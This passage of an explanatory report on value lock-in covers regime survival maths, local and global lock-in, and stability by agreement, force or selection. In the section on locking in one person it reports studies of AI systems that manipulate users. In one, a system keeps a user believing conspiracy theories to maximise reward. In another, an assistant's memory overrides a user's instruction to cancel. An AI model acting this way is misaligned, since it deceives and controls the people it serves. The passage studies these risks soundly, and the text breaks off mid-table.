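A government can achieve lock-in without removing every risk at once. If its rulers are secure for ten years and can use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on, they reach what MacAskill's Forethought essay calls "lock-in escape velocity".

The first n periods last a total of 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. Sixteen periods last about 655,000 years and seventeen about 1.3 million, so the rulers must stay in power through seventeen to pass a million years. The table compares a 5 percent risk of losing power in every period with a risk that starts at 5 percent and halves each period.

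| Periods completed | Total years | Chance of survival, 5% risk each time | Chance of survival, risk halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 30 | 90% | 93% |
| 3 | 70 | 86% | 91% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 1,310,710 | 42% | 90% |

Each period is twice as long as the last but carries the same 5 percent risk, so the risk per year halves from one period to the next. By the seventeenth period it is about one in 13 million. The rulers' chance of lasting a million years, which takes 17 periods, is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 percent. If they faced a 5 percent risk every ten years instead, they would have practically no chance. Their chance of lasting a trillion years, which takes 37 periods, is 15 percent, and their chance of lasting for ever is zero.

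If the risk per period also halves, the risks are 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on. Over infinitely many periods they add up to only 10 percent, so the chance of surviving for ever is about 90 percent.

In general, if no single period brings certain defeat, the chance of surviving for ever is above zero exactly when the risks for all periods have a finite sum. It is not enough for the risk to shrink towards zero. Suppose the risk in each period is 5 percent divided by the period's number, giving 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.67 percent and so on. The sum of these risks grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the rulers would have an 84 percent chance of lasting more than a million years but no chance of lasting for ever. In practice the difference matters little, because usable energy will eventually run out.

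Under the uncertainty definition, lock-in could happen early. If the risks really will halve, an informed observer would give the rulers a 90 percent chance of permanent power at the start of the first decade, when they have secured only ten years. MacAskill therefore thinks the "point of no return" could come well before anyone has the technology for indefinite rule.

*AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason why rulers might begin this process without wanting to rule forever. AI systems could think much faster than people and speed up the technological and social changes that cause wars and shifts of power. If politics ran a hundred times faster, a government that would have lasted 25 years might last three months. Leaders who only wanted to stay in power for the rest of their natural lives would then have to make their government far more stable than governments are today. Much of the effort might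 be needed only once, such as setting up ways to check essential AI systems, so extending the government's life from a century to many millennia might take little more. But the paper allows that each further increase in stability could take more effort than the last.

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that states can use security to gain more security. Premodern states had two centuries to make themselves safer, but their risk rose. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that decide whether to accept the existing order or rebel. In the model, as political inequality builds up, a little dissatisfaction can cause sudden collapse, and the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so their model is only a reason for caution. It also depends on factions being able to rebel. If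 AI systems took over the army and the police, rulers could perhaps keep gaining power without that danger, but they would first have to make sure that the systems stayed loyal.

The same process could help people who want to delay a permanent decision. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* gives the example of a country that leads in AI and pauses its most advanced development for one month. When the month ends, its leaders might decide they need another, and then several more. A short pause is easier to agree on than one lasting decades, and it gives people time to judge whether they need a longer one.

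### Does every society lock in eventually?

One argument holds that any society with a fixed yearly chance of entering an inescapable state will eventually be locked in. It uses the survival formula, with h now standing for that yearly chance. Karnofsky makes the argument more persuasive by pointing out that a society opposed to lock-in has to keep opposing it, while a few years under a government that favours lock-in might lock the society in indefinitely.

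However, a society could avoid lock-in indefinitely by making it less likely each century. If the chance were 5 percent in the first century and halved in every later one, the society would have a 90 percent chance of never locking in. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if stable states that are fairly likely today become permanently very unlikely, something must already have become stable. The society would have made at least its own openness stable.

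The argument also assumes that the state is inescapable, but a weaker premise would do. If a society has a one in 1,000 chance each year of entering a very stable state, and a one in ten million chance each year of leaving it, it will spend about 99.99 percent of the long run in such states. These states could differ from one another. A state religion might last ten million years and then be followed by an atheist dictatorship. The argument would then show that most of the future will be stable, but not that any particular set of values will last forever.

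The argument also doesn't show which inescapable state a society will enter. Extinction is one such state, because a species can't recover from it. If extinction were nine times as likely each year as all other kinds of lock-in combined, 90 percent of societies would die out before any other kind occurred. The argument would still be correct, but we would learn little from it about dictators or religions.

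### Effects that wash out

An arrangement can last for a very long time even if the event that established it makes no lasting difference. The philosopher Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) models this possibility. After someone tries to put the world into a certain state, later outside events, which Tarsney calls exogenous nullifying events, can cancel the effect of the attempt. They can push the world out of that state or bring it about even if the attempt failed.

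For example, a religion might win control of the world by a narrow margin and then have a one in ten million chance each year of losing it. If it had lost the contest, it would have had a one in 1,000 chance each year of winning later, after which it would have been just as secure. The rate of nullifying events, r, is the sum of the two chances, and the difference the original victory makes shrinks in proportion to exp(−rt), where t is the number of years since the victory. After 5,000 years, less than 1 percent of it is left. The religion will probably rule for millions of years, but it would probably have done so even if it had lost at first. In the earlier model of landowners and citizens, the effect of the starting regime fades for the same reason.

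If an effect is worth the same amount each year it lasts, and r is the constant chance that it ends in any given year, its expected total value is that amount multiplied by 1/r. If r is one in 1,000, the expected total is a thousand years' worth. Nobody knows r, and a small chance that it is very low can account for most of the expected value. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that r is one in 1,000 and a 1 percent chance that it is one in a million. The likely case contributes 990 years' worth to the expected total, and the unlikely one contributes 10,000. Tarsney concludes that someone who simply maximises expected value has a strong case for trying to influence the far future, but that on some plausible assumptions the case depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

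### From a lifetime to a trillion years

Claims about lock-in often leave out how long it is supposed to last, although the required hazard rate varies enormously.

| Period | Highest constant hazard for a 90% chance of survival | Additional threat |
|---|---|---|
| A lifetime of 80 years | 1 in 760 a year | Wars, coups and new leaders |
| 5,000 years | 1 in 47,000 | Hundreds of generations of changing views |
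| 1 million years | 1 in 9.5 million | Very large asteroids and volcanic eruptions |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 9.5 billion | A hotter Sun that kills Earth's plants and animals |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 9.5 trillion | Unknown physical events |

For a ruler who cares only about their own lifetime, a hazard of one in 1,000 is low enough. Over a million years, even natural disasters matter. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. That is one in a million per year, which would give civilisation a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years even if nothing else could go wrong. But a civilisation run by AI systems could be much harder to destroy. The AI systems would not catch biological diseases, and they could use nuclear power or stored energy if dust blocked the Sun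 for several years.

*AGI and Lock-in* is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth. It considers it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, and says the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent. It regards the claims about storing values and defending a dominant institution as solid, but is less sure that AI systems would adopt and keep the intended goals.

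These figures are about whether anyone could build such a society, not whether anyone will. They also cannot be converted into an average hazard rate. Suppose a society has a 20 percent chance of a hazard that is practically zero and an 80 percent chance of a hazard of one in 1,000. Its chance of lasting a million years is then about 20 percent. Averaging the two hazards first would give one in 1,250, which wrongly implies that the society has practically no chance of lasting that long.

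An institution could most easily last a million years by stopping economic growth, scientific research and moral philosophy, which would remove many sources of change. This is one reason why *AGI and Lock-in* expresses such high confidence that lock-in could last that long. But stopping them may also make it impossible to last much longer, because plants and animals will probably die out on Earth in one to two billion years, and the Sun will probably consume the planet in seven or eight billion. To survive that, the institution would have to develop the technology to leave, and so accept some of the change it had tried to prevent.

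## Local and global lock-in

Lock-in can be global, covering all of Earth-originating civilisation, or local, covering one country, group or person. Its reach, meaning how many people and how much territory it covers, is separate from how long it lasts. For example, an institution that outlives the Earth might still govern only one small settlement.

| | Short duration | Long duration |
|---|---|---|
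| Small reach | An AI assistant keeps one person attached to a conspiracy theory for five years | An isolated star system keeps its founders' religion for a million years |
| Large reach | A world government imposes one religion for fifty years and then falls | One set of values governs all Earth-originating life for a billion years |

Reach can affect duration, however, because a local arrangement has outsiders who may disrupt it.

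### Locking in one person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes how lock-in could happen at the smallest scale, with an AI system locking in a single user's preferences. Developers often train AI systems with a reward function, which scores each action by how much the user approves of it, and they usually assume that the user's preferences stay the same. The paper instead allows for preferences that change, including because of the AI system's own actions.

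In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first and would score the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each further exposure at +100. If the system stopped showing them, he would return to his original views.

Now suppose that developers learn Bob's reward function while he is a believer, and train the system to maximise

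R₀(a₁) + R₀(a₂) + R₀(a₃) + …,

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the system's actions and R₀ scores them all by Bob's preferences at the start. The best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he somehow stopped believing, the system would convert him again, because his new preferences would not count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Learning his preferences again every month might not help, since Bob would still be a believer and would ask for more of the same.

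An AI system can also lock in preferences by preventing experiences that would change them. For example, a robot shares a kitchen with someone who cares about delivering plates but not onions. Their liking for onions starts at 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each onion they deliver moves it halfway from its current value to 1. A robot that optimises for their initial preferences has a reason to stop them from ever delivering the first onion, even when delivering it would improve the kitchen's score.

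Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that allows only policies that every possible version of the user would rate at least as highly as doing nothing. The rule allows only doing nothing in Bob's case. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that this rule would often result in inaction, and propose limits on how an AI system may change people. One limit is on how much users would regret the outcome, judged by their final preferences. Bob the believer would regret nothing, so this limit could protect him only alongside others, such as Kanwal and Tran's proposed limits on manipulation.

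A related problem arises when an assistant with a long memory lets its picture of a user from earlier conversations override the user's current request. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants, some of whom received a letter that suspended an arrangement when the instruction had been to cancel it. Three-quarters of those who received this letter sent it, including 11 who still said they wanted to cancel. Yang calls this a form of lock-in, but a person who notices the mistake can send another letter. It would be lock-in in this report's sense only if the assistant were very likely to keep overriding what the user wants.

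### From one user to a population

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when everyone has a personal assistant. Each person's values move towards whatever suits their current circumstances, while the assistant pulls them back towards its picture of their past values. If circumstances change at a steady rate, and we ignore the influence of other people, the person's values end up

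(α + λ)/(λw)

steps behind. Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person learns from circumstances.

In the model's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1 and w is 0.05, which gives a delay of 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull, the delay would be 20 steps. An assistant that updated five times as fast would cut the delay to 24 steps, and one that updated ten times as slowly would raise it to 220.

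Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a risk of value lock-in, but in this version of the model values keep changing as fast as circumstances do, after a delay. They would stop changing if w fell to zero, perhaps because people dealt with the world entirely through their assistants. In simulations of 1,000 people, a stronger pull also slowed the whole population's recovery from a sudden change in circumstances.

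Carroll and colleagues distinguish reward lock-in from the lock-in of a whole society's values, but say the two might overlap if such assistants were widespread and people used them for long periods. Even then, values could still vary from person to person, since each assistant would preserve a different set.

### Leaving and competing

Bob might escape if he deleted the app. Similarly, one might argue that no country can be locked in for good, because its people can leave and outsiders can overtake it. This argument has four premises:

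1. People are able to leave.
2. Somewhere better exists.
3. Their departure hurts the rulers.
4. Rivals can grow stronger than the locked-in country.

Pressure from people who leave depends on the first three premises, while pressure from competitors depends mainly on the fourth and could continue even if nobody left.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation or state. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He thought the United States owed its existence and growth to millions of people who had chosen exit. But emigrants may do little to change the countries they leave, since they are no longer there to protest.

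In East Germany, by contrast, mass emigration and demonstrations together brought down the communist regime in 1989, after forty years in which exit and voice had mostly been alternatives (Hirschman 1993). The case supports the first three premises. Once people found a way out, they could go to a richer and freer state that shared their language, and the regime could not easily replace them.

Outsiders can also change a country without attacking it or taking in its people, simply because its elite knows that life is better elsewhere. *AGI and Lock-in* reports Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously "richer and happier".

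Japan's return to firearms after the American fleet arrived in 1853 illustrates the fourth premise. The fleet ended Japan's suppression of guns without conquering the country, by showing the government how dangerous the policy had become.

### When rulers no longer need people

In all these cases, rulers needed human workers and soldiers. If machines did the work and the fighting, each premise would become less certain.

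**People are able to leave.** Hirschman initially assumed that people generally lose nothing by leaving unless they feel loyal, which is more realistic for customers than for citizens behind a guarded border. AI could make borders much easier to guard. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme option, assigning one AI system to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips that could probably match a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. The price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would be about $2,400 a year after two decades. A regime would probably not need to watch everyone so closely, and it would not need to watch people at all if it had designed them to want to stay.

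The elite of a locked-in country may lose faith in its system when they see that other countries are richer, as Soviet party members did. They would have less reason to if AI systems ran the economy and made the country as rich as its neighbours, which might be possible. The neighbours might still be freer, but this would matter only to people who valued freedom and knew what life was like elsewhere.

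**Their departure hurts the rulers.** Automation weakens this premise most. If people produce everything and half of them leave, output falls by about half. If people produce only 1 percent of output and machines produce the rest, the same exodus reduces output by half a percent. Rulers could even benefit from letting their opponents go. Suppose 30 of every 100 citizens oppose the regime and 20 of those opponents leave. Opponents then make up 12.5 percent of the remaining 80 citizens, down from 30 percent of the original 100, and the regime loses almost no production. Exit would still hurt rulers who wanted worshippers or an audience, but those rulers might be able to create new ones.

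**Rivals can grow stronger.** A locked-in country that automates still faces this danger because its rivals can automate too. If its economy grows by 1 percent a year and an equally large rival's grows by 3 percent, the rival's economy will be about seven times as large after a century. But the country need not fall behind if it locks in its values and lets its technology improve. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that technological progress alone is unlikely to change an institution's values. Even a much larger rival may be unable to conquer the country if defence is far easier than attack.

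In such a world, stronger rivals would probably threaten a locked-in country far more than emigration would. The argument that local lock-in is never final would then depend mostly on at least one rival remaining willing and able to overpower that country.

### How local lock-in becomes global

A country might escape this danger by becoming the dominant power. Forethought gives the US Founding Fathers as a possible example. Their constitution originally applied to about four million people. If the United States built superintelligence first, and AGI then enforced worldwide institutions based on the same liberal ideas, some of the founders' values could shape the entire long-term future.

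Trying to stop any one country from becoming dominant could also lead to global lock-in. MacAskill has suggested international rules to prevent any single country from becoming too populous. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson replies that a central power able to limit competition between nations might itself lock in values everywhere.

Forethought points out that a country could also keep a fixed share of the world's power indefinitely. Suppose a country that permits torture always controls 5 percent of civilisation's resources. Those who control the other 95 percent could still change their own values and laws, but nobody could ever enforce a worldwide ban on torture. This is not global value lock-in, because other powerful actors could still adopt almost any values, but it does settle one fact about civilisation as a whole. If civilisation spread to 100 billion stars, the country's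 share would be equivalent to five billion of them.

Finally, every region could become locked in separately. Suppose each of 200 countries has an independent 1 percent chance per year of locking in its values and never escaping. On average, half would be locked in after about 69 years and the last after about 590 years. The chances would probably not be independent, though. Each country that locks in may leave dissidents elsewhere with one fewer refuge and reformers with one fewer example to cite, which could speed up the process.

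In the end, values could be locked in globally, although they might differ between countries and nobody would rule the world. This could happen without anyone intending it, and there would be no open society to put pressure on the others.

### When nobody can unite the world

Local groups can also make global unity impossible by settling space in different directions until they are too far apart to coordinate. In a galaxy about 100,000 light years across, sending a message from one edge to the other and getting a reply would take about 200,000 years. A central government would be too slow to settle disputes across such distances, and distant groups might be unable to enforce agreements with one another.

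Here, plurality (the existence of many independent authorities) is locked in, but each group's values and institutions can still change. This happens, for example, when star systems are too well defended to conquer.

Scattering does not guarantee a variety of values, however, even if it creates many separate authorities. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if every expedition set out with the same stable values, the groups could still hold them after millions of years without contact. They might develop different methods, but they could agree before leaving on how to resolve any differences if they met again.

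The order of events therefore matters. If groups with different values leave before anyone can stop them, no single power may ever be able to reunite them. But if one institution already dominates Earth, it has a strong reason to block unauthorised departures, because those who escaped could build a rival civilisation. Once it had sent out its own settlers and controlled all the resources within reach, it could probably stop worrying, since anyone who left would have nowhere to build. Emigration into space might be the only kind of exit that still threatened rulers who had no use for their subjects, and only until they controlled those resources.

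### Competitors from elsewhere

Hanson expects that even a power that dominated our civilisation would face competition from "grabby aliens", meaning expanding alien civilisations, in roughly a billion years, so he says "forever just isn't at issue". *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that we probably wouldn't see another civilisation for billions of years, even on assumptions quite favourable to aliens.

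"Global" can therefore only refer to Earth-originating civilisation. An empire that ruled every human settlement would be one local power among others once it met aliens, who might already be stronger. The argument from outside competition would then apply again. Aliens might conquer the empire, or change it just by showing its rulers a better way to live. The lock-in could survive the meeting if neither side could take territory the other already occupied and neither was open to persuasion.

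Hanson's point is a good objection to claims that lock-in could last forever, but not to claims that it could last a million years, since he expects about a billion years to pass before contact. It may not rule out lock-in that lasts as long as usable resources do. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years space will have expanded so much that travellers could reach at most a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. An institution that controlled its whole cluster of galaxies by then would never meet an outsider again, even though it would control only a tiny part of the universe.

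## Stability by agreement, by enforcement and by selection

Three hypothetical societies have each held for a million years that hard work is the highest good, and always will. In the first, everyone agrees after thinking about the question freely and at length. In the second, most people would rather work less, but the police arrest anyone who says so. In the third, nobody punishes idleness, but groups that valued leisure produced less than their rivals and gradually lost their land to those rivals. People in all three would give the same answer in a survey, though many in the second would be lying.

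All three societies meet the persistence definition of lock-in. Under the uncertainty definition, values that were certain to win don't count as locked in. *AGI and Lock-in* considers the view that Darwinian pressure is certain to drive intelligent life towards maximal reproductive fitness. If that view is right, the third society's values would not count as locked in. The first society's values would not count either if moral reflection reliably leads to one higher goal. Enforced values usually do count, since a different faction could have won.

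The kind of society that will emerge may also be uncertain. If a world could come under a dictator, end up in unrestrained competition or set up institutions for reflection, the event that determines which of these happens is a lock-in event, even if reflection could lead to only one conclusion.

### What reflective convergence would require

Reflective convergence is agreement that people with different starting points reach through free and informed reflection. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse examine a demanding form of it, in which most people with power come to understand accurately what makes the future good and are motivated to pursue it. The first society could be stable without that accurate understanding, because its people could work forever for a mistaken ideal if reflection never revealed the mistake.

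Convergence requires people whose motivation would lead them to change what they do if they learned that something else was better. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, further reflection about what is best will not change what she does.

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this agreement would last, because these goods are useful for almost any goal. Once technology lets people pursue their goals more precisely, someone who values only pleasure might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences left, a life that someone who values satisfying preferences might think worth very little.

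Some present agreement also comes from pressure rather than argument. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. As they do more, small differences in how they reflect could lead them to very different views, especially if they redesign their own minds or rely on AI advisers with different training. Similarly, two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres can be at most 20 metres apart, but if they walk 100 miles in directions that differ by only 10 degrees, they end up about 17 miles apart.

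Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread over the past few centuries for reasons other than reflection leading people to the same values. They may have spread because of who won the Second World War and the Cold War, because they suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with one another have reasons to conform. None of these explanations would lead us to expect further convergence once human labour has lost its economic value.

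The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there are objective moral facts, the truth about morality may strike most people as alien, and they may refuse to learn it, or learn it but not act on it. If there are no such facts, nothing guides people with different starting points to the same view. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

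This is a stronger argument against reaching an excellent future than against reaching a stable one. MacAskill and Moorhouse require nearly exact agreement because they think only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible. The first society, by contrast, needs to agree only that hard work is the highest good. Guive Assadi also points out, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, that values could converge without any objective moral facts. Much apparent moral disagreement may be about what policies would achieve, and people's values might become similar once they had corrected their errors. AI could help people settle those disagreements and correct those errors, but only if they want their values examined. As Forethought observes, politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice.

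### Agreement or a balance of forces

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that free institutions lead reasonable people to lasting disagreement about religion and morality, and that only oppressive state power could keep everyone committed to a single doctrine. He hoped instead for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different doctrines support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons.

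Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce between rivals. In sixteenth-century Europe, Catholics and Protestants might tolerate each other where neither could win, but either would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. An overlapping consensus would survive such a shift in power, because the stronger group would still believe in toleration. Rawls later called this kind of stability "stability for the right reasons".

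Forethought describes a future in which most people turn the Milky Way into a pleasant world by ordinary standards, while a minority who want the greatest possible total wellbeing settle all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want. If the minority then discovered a weapon that would let it take the Milky Way too, an attack would show that the peace had depended on a balance of forces. But if the minority held back because it thought breaking the agreement would be wrong, the peace would be stable for the right reasons.

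A balance of forces can still last a very long time if, as with well-defended star systems, attack never pays.

### Who wants the dystopia?

Agreement can also sustain a terrible society. Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a civilisation locked into a form with little or no value. According to the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, he classifies such societies by how many of their people want them.

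| Type | Who wants it? | Example | What sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired | Nobody | Everyone gives themselves electric shocks | No one can safely be the first to stop |
| Enforced | Some people | The regime in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | The rulers' use of force |
| Desired | Most people | Unconscious machines replace all conscious beings | The inhabitants' approval |

The blogger Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. A person who refuses to join in a killing therefore becomes the next victim. All the citizens hate the system, but it survives because they cannot coordinate to end it.

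This society has violence, but no ruler uses it to get their way. Other undesired dystopias need no violence. For example, people may use up a shared resource because each of them gains by using it without restraint. Only the enforced type depends on one group forcing its wishes on another.

The third example, from Bostrom, is a world in which people have handed all work and decisions to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious. This world might look prosperous while containing nobody whose welfare mattered, and the digital minds might still insist that their lives were worth living.

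Whether a society is a dystopia depends on one's moral theory. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible might regard a permanently comfortable world as a dystopia because people could have achieved so much more. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not object to Bostrom's unconscious world.

### Takeover and competition

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson says that *What We Owe the Future* mixes up two very different processes. One is a kind of enforcement, in which an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. The other is selection, in which evolving groups compete in a stable environment until the fittest values become the most common.

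Selection can work without force or persuasion. Suppose people who save most of their income own 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. They would own half of the world's wealth in a little under 500 years and 99 percent in a little under a thousand. Forethought suggests that this could favour altruists, who may save more to help future people. But it would also favour patient people with selfish or misguided aims, and selection would have no time to work if people made the major decisions soon.

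Competition can also lead to a result that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone else had to move away, die or take up farming.

Such a result could last if technology stopped advancing, because the same practices might then remain advantageous forever. It could also last if competition changed what people want, so that even if they later stopped competing, they would choose a future their ancestors would have rejected.

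Hanson's distinction matters because a remedy for one process may cause the other. MacAskill wants to limit competition between values so that humanity can reflect, perhaps for centuries, before it does anything irreversible. He admits that this involves a "lock-in paradox", because it requires locking in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects to population limits on the grounds that the power enforcing them might itself lock in values, and the same objection applies here. He expects values to converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He also thinks a takeover is otherwise fairly unlikely. Immortality alone would not cause one, because immortal beings can go on competing, and he doubts that a single AI system will suddenly outgrow everyone else.

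The best reply is that unregulated competition can end in a takeover too. MacAskill argues that if nobody restrains it, the ideologies that produce the greatest military power will suppress the rest. A central power is also not the only possible restraint. Assadi describes three conditions that could each prevent competition from determining the future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that are harmful but give an advantage.
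- **Strong coordination** could let many states agree not to use them. For example, each state might deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the agreement.
- **A strong defensive advantage** could let each group live as it liked without keeping up with its rivals. Hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them.

If competition is bound to determine the future when all three are missing, the chance that it will do so is at least

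P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

With illustrative values of 50, 60 and 50 percent, the result is 15 percent. If fear of tyranny led people to reduce the chance of a world government from 50 percent to 20 percent, and nothing else changed, the result would rise to 24 percent.

Hanson's worry is therefore a serious objection to a world government, but a weaker one to treaties. Assadi agrees that a world government would increase the risk of global tyranny. Countries can cheat on treaties, however. In a 2015 contest, programmers competed to write software for checking nuclear disarmament that looked sound but contained a hidden flaw. The winning program would accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. An inspectorate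 able to catch every such trick might need much of the power that Hanson fears.

### People designed to approve

A society whose rulers have designed its people to love hard work is harder to classify. It needs no police, like a society kept stable by agreement. But its people agree because their rulers wanted them to, which makes it more like a society kept stable by enforcement.

*Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, discusses a milder version of this problem. Jon Elster retells the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He calls this an adaptive preference, one that people adjust to what they can get. If only satisfied preferences matter, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he dislikes them only because he can't have them, so his dislike can hardly justify keeping them from him. Similarly, a regime that creates its people's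 approval can hardly cite that approval in its defence.

Not all adaptive preferences are suspect, though. A footballer who loses a leg and comes to love chess need not be deceiving himself. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are rational, and that we can tell which ones are by how people appraise their own preferences. This test works for the footballer but not for the designed citizens, because their rulers could also have designed them to approve of their love of work.

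Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks instead at how a preference arose. An influence is covert if it could not explain the preference once the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience leaves wanting some. Anyone who learns of the trick will either find another reason to want ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. The influence on the fox's preference is covert too, because he could not sincerely keep calling the grapes sour if he knew why he did so.

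But rulers could design people openly. Schools might teach every child exactly how and why the rulers made them love work, and the children might be grateful. This influence would not be covert. Colburn leaves open whether freedom from covert influence is enough to make a preference a person's own, so the account is not refuted by this case but does not settle it.

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, discusses women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but did not think of their situation as wrong. After a government programme taught them about their conditions, they began to demand better services. Nussbaum concludes that we should judge a society by what its people are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health, as well as by whether they are satisfied.

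By this standard, we can condemn a regime that nobody complains about. The standard is harder to apply if the rulers have also changed what people need. Citizens whose bodies never tire, for example, would not be harmed by long hours as we would. But the Indian women's acceptance ended when they learned more, which suggests another test, whether people would still accept the regime if they knew more.

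### Would a good reason change it?

The test is whether an arrangement would change if the people living under it heard a good reason against it, such as a discovery by doctors that long working hours halve people's lifespans.

- In the society that agrees, the doctors publish their results, and people debate them and shorten the working day.
- In the society that suppresses dissent, the police arrest the doctors.
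- In the society shaped by competition, everyone is convinced, but any group that works less will lose its land to a group that does not.
- In the designed society, everyone understands the evidence and keeps working, because the rulers made them value work more than life.

Only the first society passes the test, although people in the designed society are just as content. A society can also fail the test without censorship or closed minds, if its people cannot act on what they know.

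Even the first society may find it difficult to pass, because people who all agree have little reason to look for objections. Forethought uses "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. It suggests that a viatopia would probably contain many different moral views.

The main weakness of the test is that people disagree about what counts as a good reason. The designed citizens would deny that a shorter life is a good reason to work less. Someone who believes in objective moral facts can say they are mistaken. Someone who doesn't might, as Forethought suggests, appeal to the preferences people would have after ideal reflection. But the designed citizens might reflect for a thousand years and still prefer work. There would then be no good reason against their society by their own standards, and it would not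 fail the test.

A narrower version avoids this dispute by using only reasons that people already accept. If citizens work hard because they think hard work prolongs life, evidence that it shortens life should change what they do. This version is easier to apply, but it would not detect that somebody else chose a population's final values if the population still responded to every factual discovery.

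People also need time to understand a reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If he was unmoved after an afternoon, that would not show that he could never understand. But a society that changed course after every clever speech would be gullible, so the arrangement must withstand bad arguments as well as respond to good ones. Some ideas might be so catchy that most people who considered them would adopt them and then resist any further change.

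Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a society would pass. A society that has not changed its mind for a million years may have had no good reason to, or may be unable to. Outsiders could check whether critics are free to publish and whether the society has given up smaller customs in response to contrary evidence, but neither would prove that it would give up its deepest values.

A society can pass the test and still be locked in, as Finnveden's open-minded democracy is. If hard work is the highest good, the first society's values may last as long as those the police enforce in the second. The difference between the two societies would matter only if people in the first were wrong about hard work.

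## Fixed goals that drive continuing change

A society can keep changing after its values are locked in. Two hypothetical societies both value grand temples above everything else and will never change their minds. The first has kept the same way of life for a million years. Its masons build the same temple from the same stone every century, and nobody is allowed to suggest another method. The second wants each temple to be grander than the last. Its engineers have moved from stone to steel to materials unknown today, its economy has grown a millionfold, and its people have settled other planets to find more room.

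The first society is in static lock-in, in which the visible state stops changing. The second is in dynamic lock-in, in which the visible state keeps changing while a goal, a rule of change or a range of possible paths stays fixed.

In the second society, every successful proposal makes temples grander, and a proposal to close a quarry to save a forest fails. A visitor could still easily mistake the society for a free one, because its architects argue in public and an unknown inventor can transform an industry within a few years.

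A fixed goal may drive much of a locked-in society's inventiveness. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that more resources help with a wide variety of goals, including building the grandest possible temples. An AI system or dictator with any of these goals would therefore have a reason to settle other star systems, so rapid growth and exploration are poor evidence that a society's direction can still change.

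### Fixed points, cycles and bounded regions

Forethought compares history to a roulette ball that bounces unpredictably before it drops into a slot, and to a ball that rolls over hills until it settles in a valley. Both balls end up at rest, but a changing system can also settle down in other ways.

A standard model of a fish population shows three of them. Let x be the number of fish in a lake, as a share of the number that would eat all the food and die out. Next year's share is

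r × x × (1 − x),

where r measures how fast the fish breed and 1 − x allows for crowding.

| r | What the population does | Name | Social equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Settles at 0.6 and stays there | Fixed point | Stagnation |
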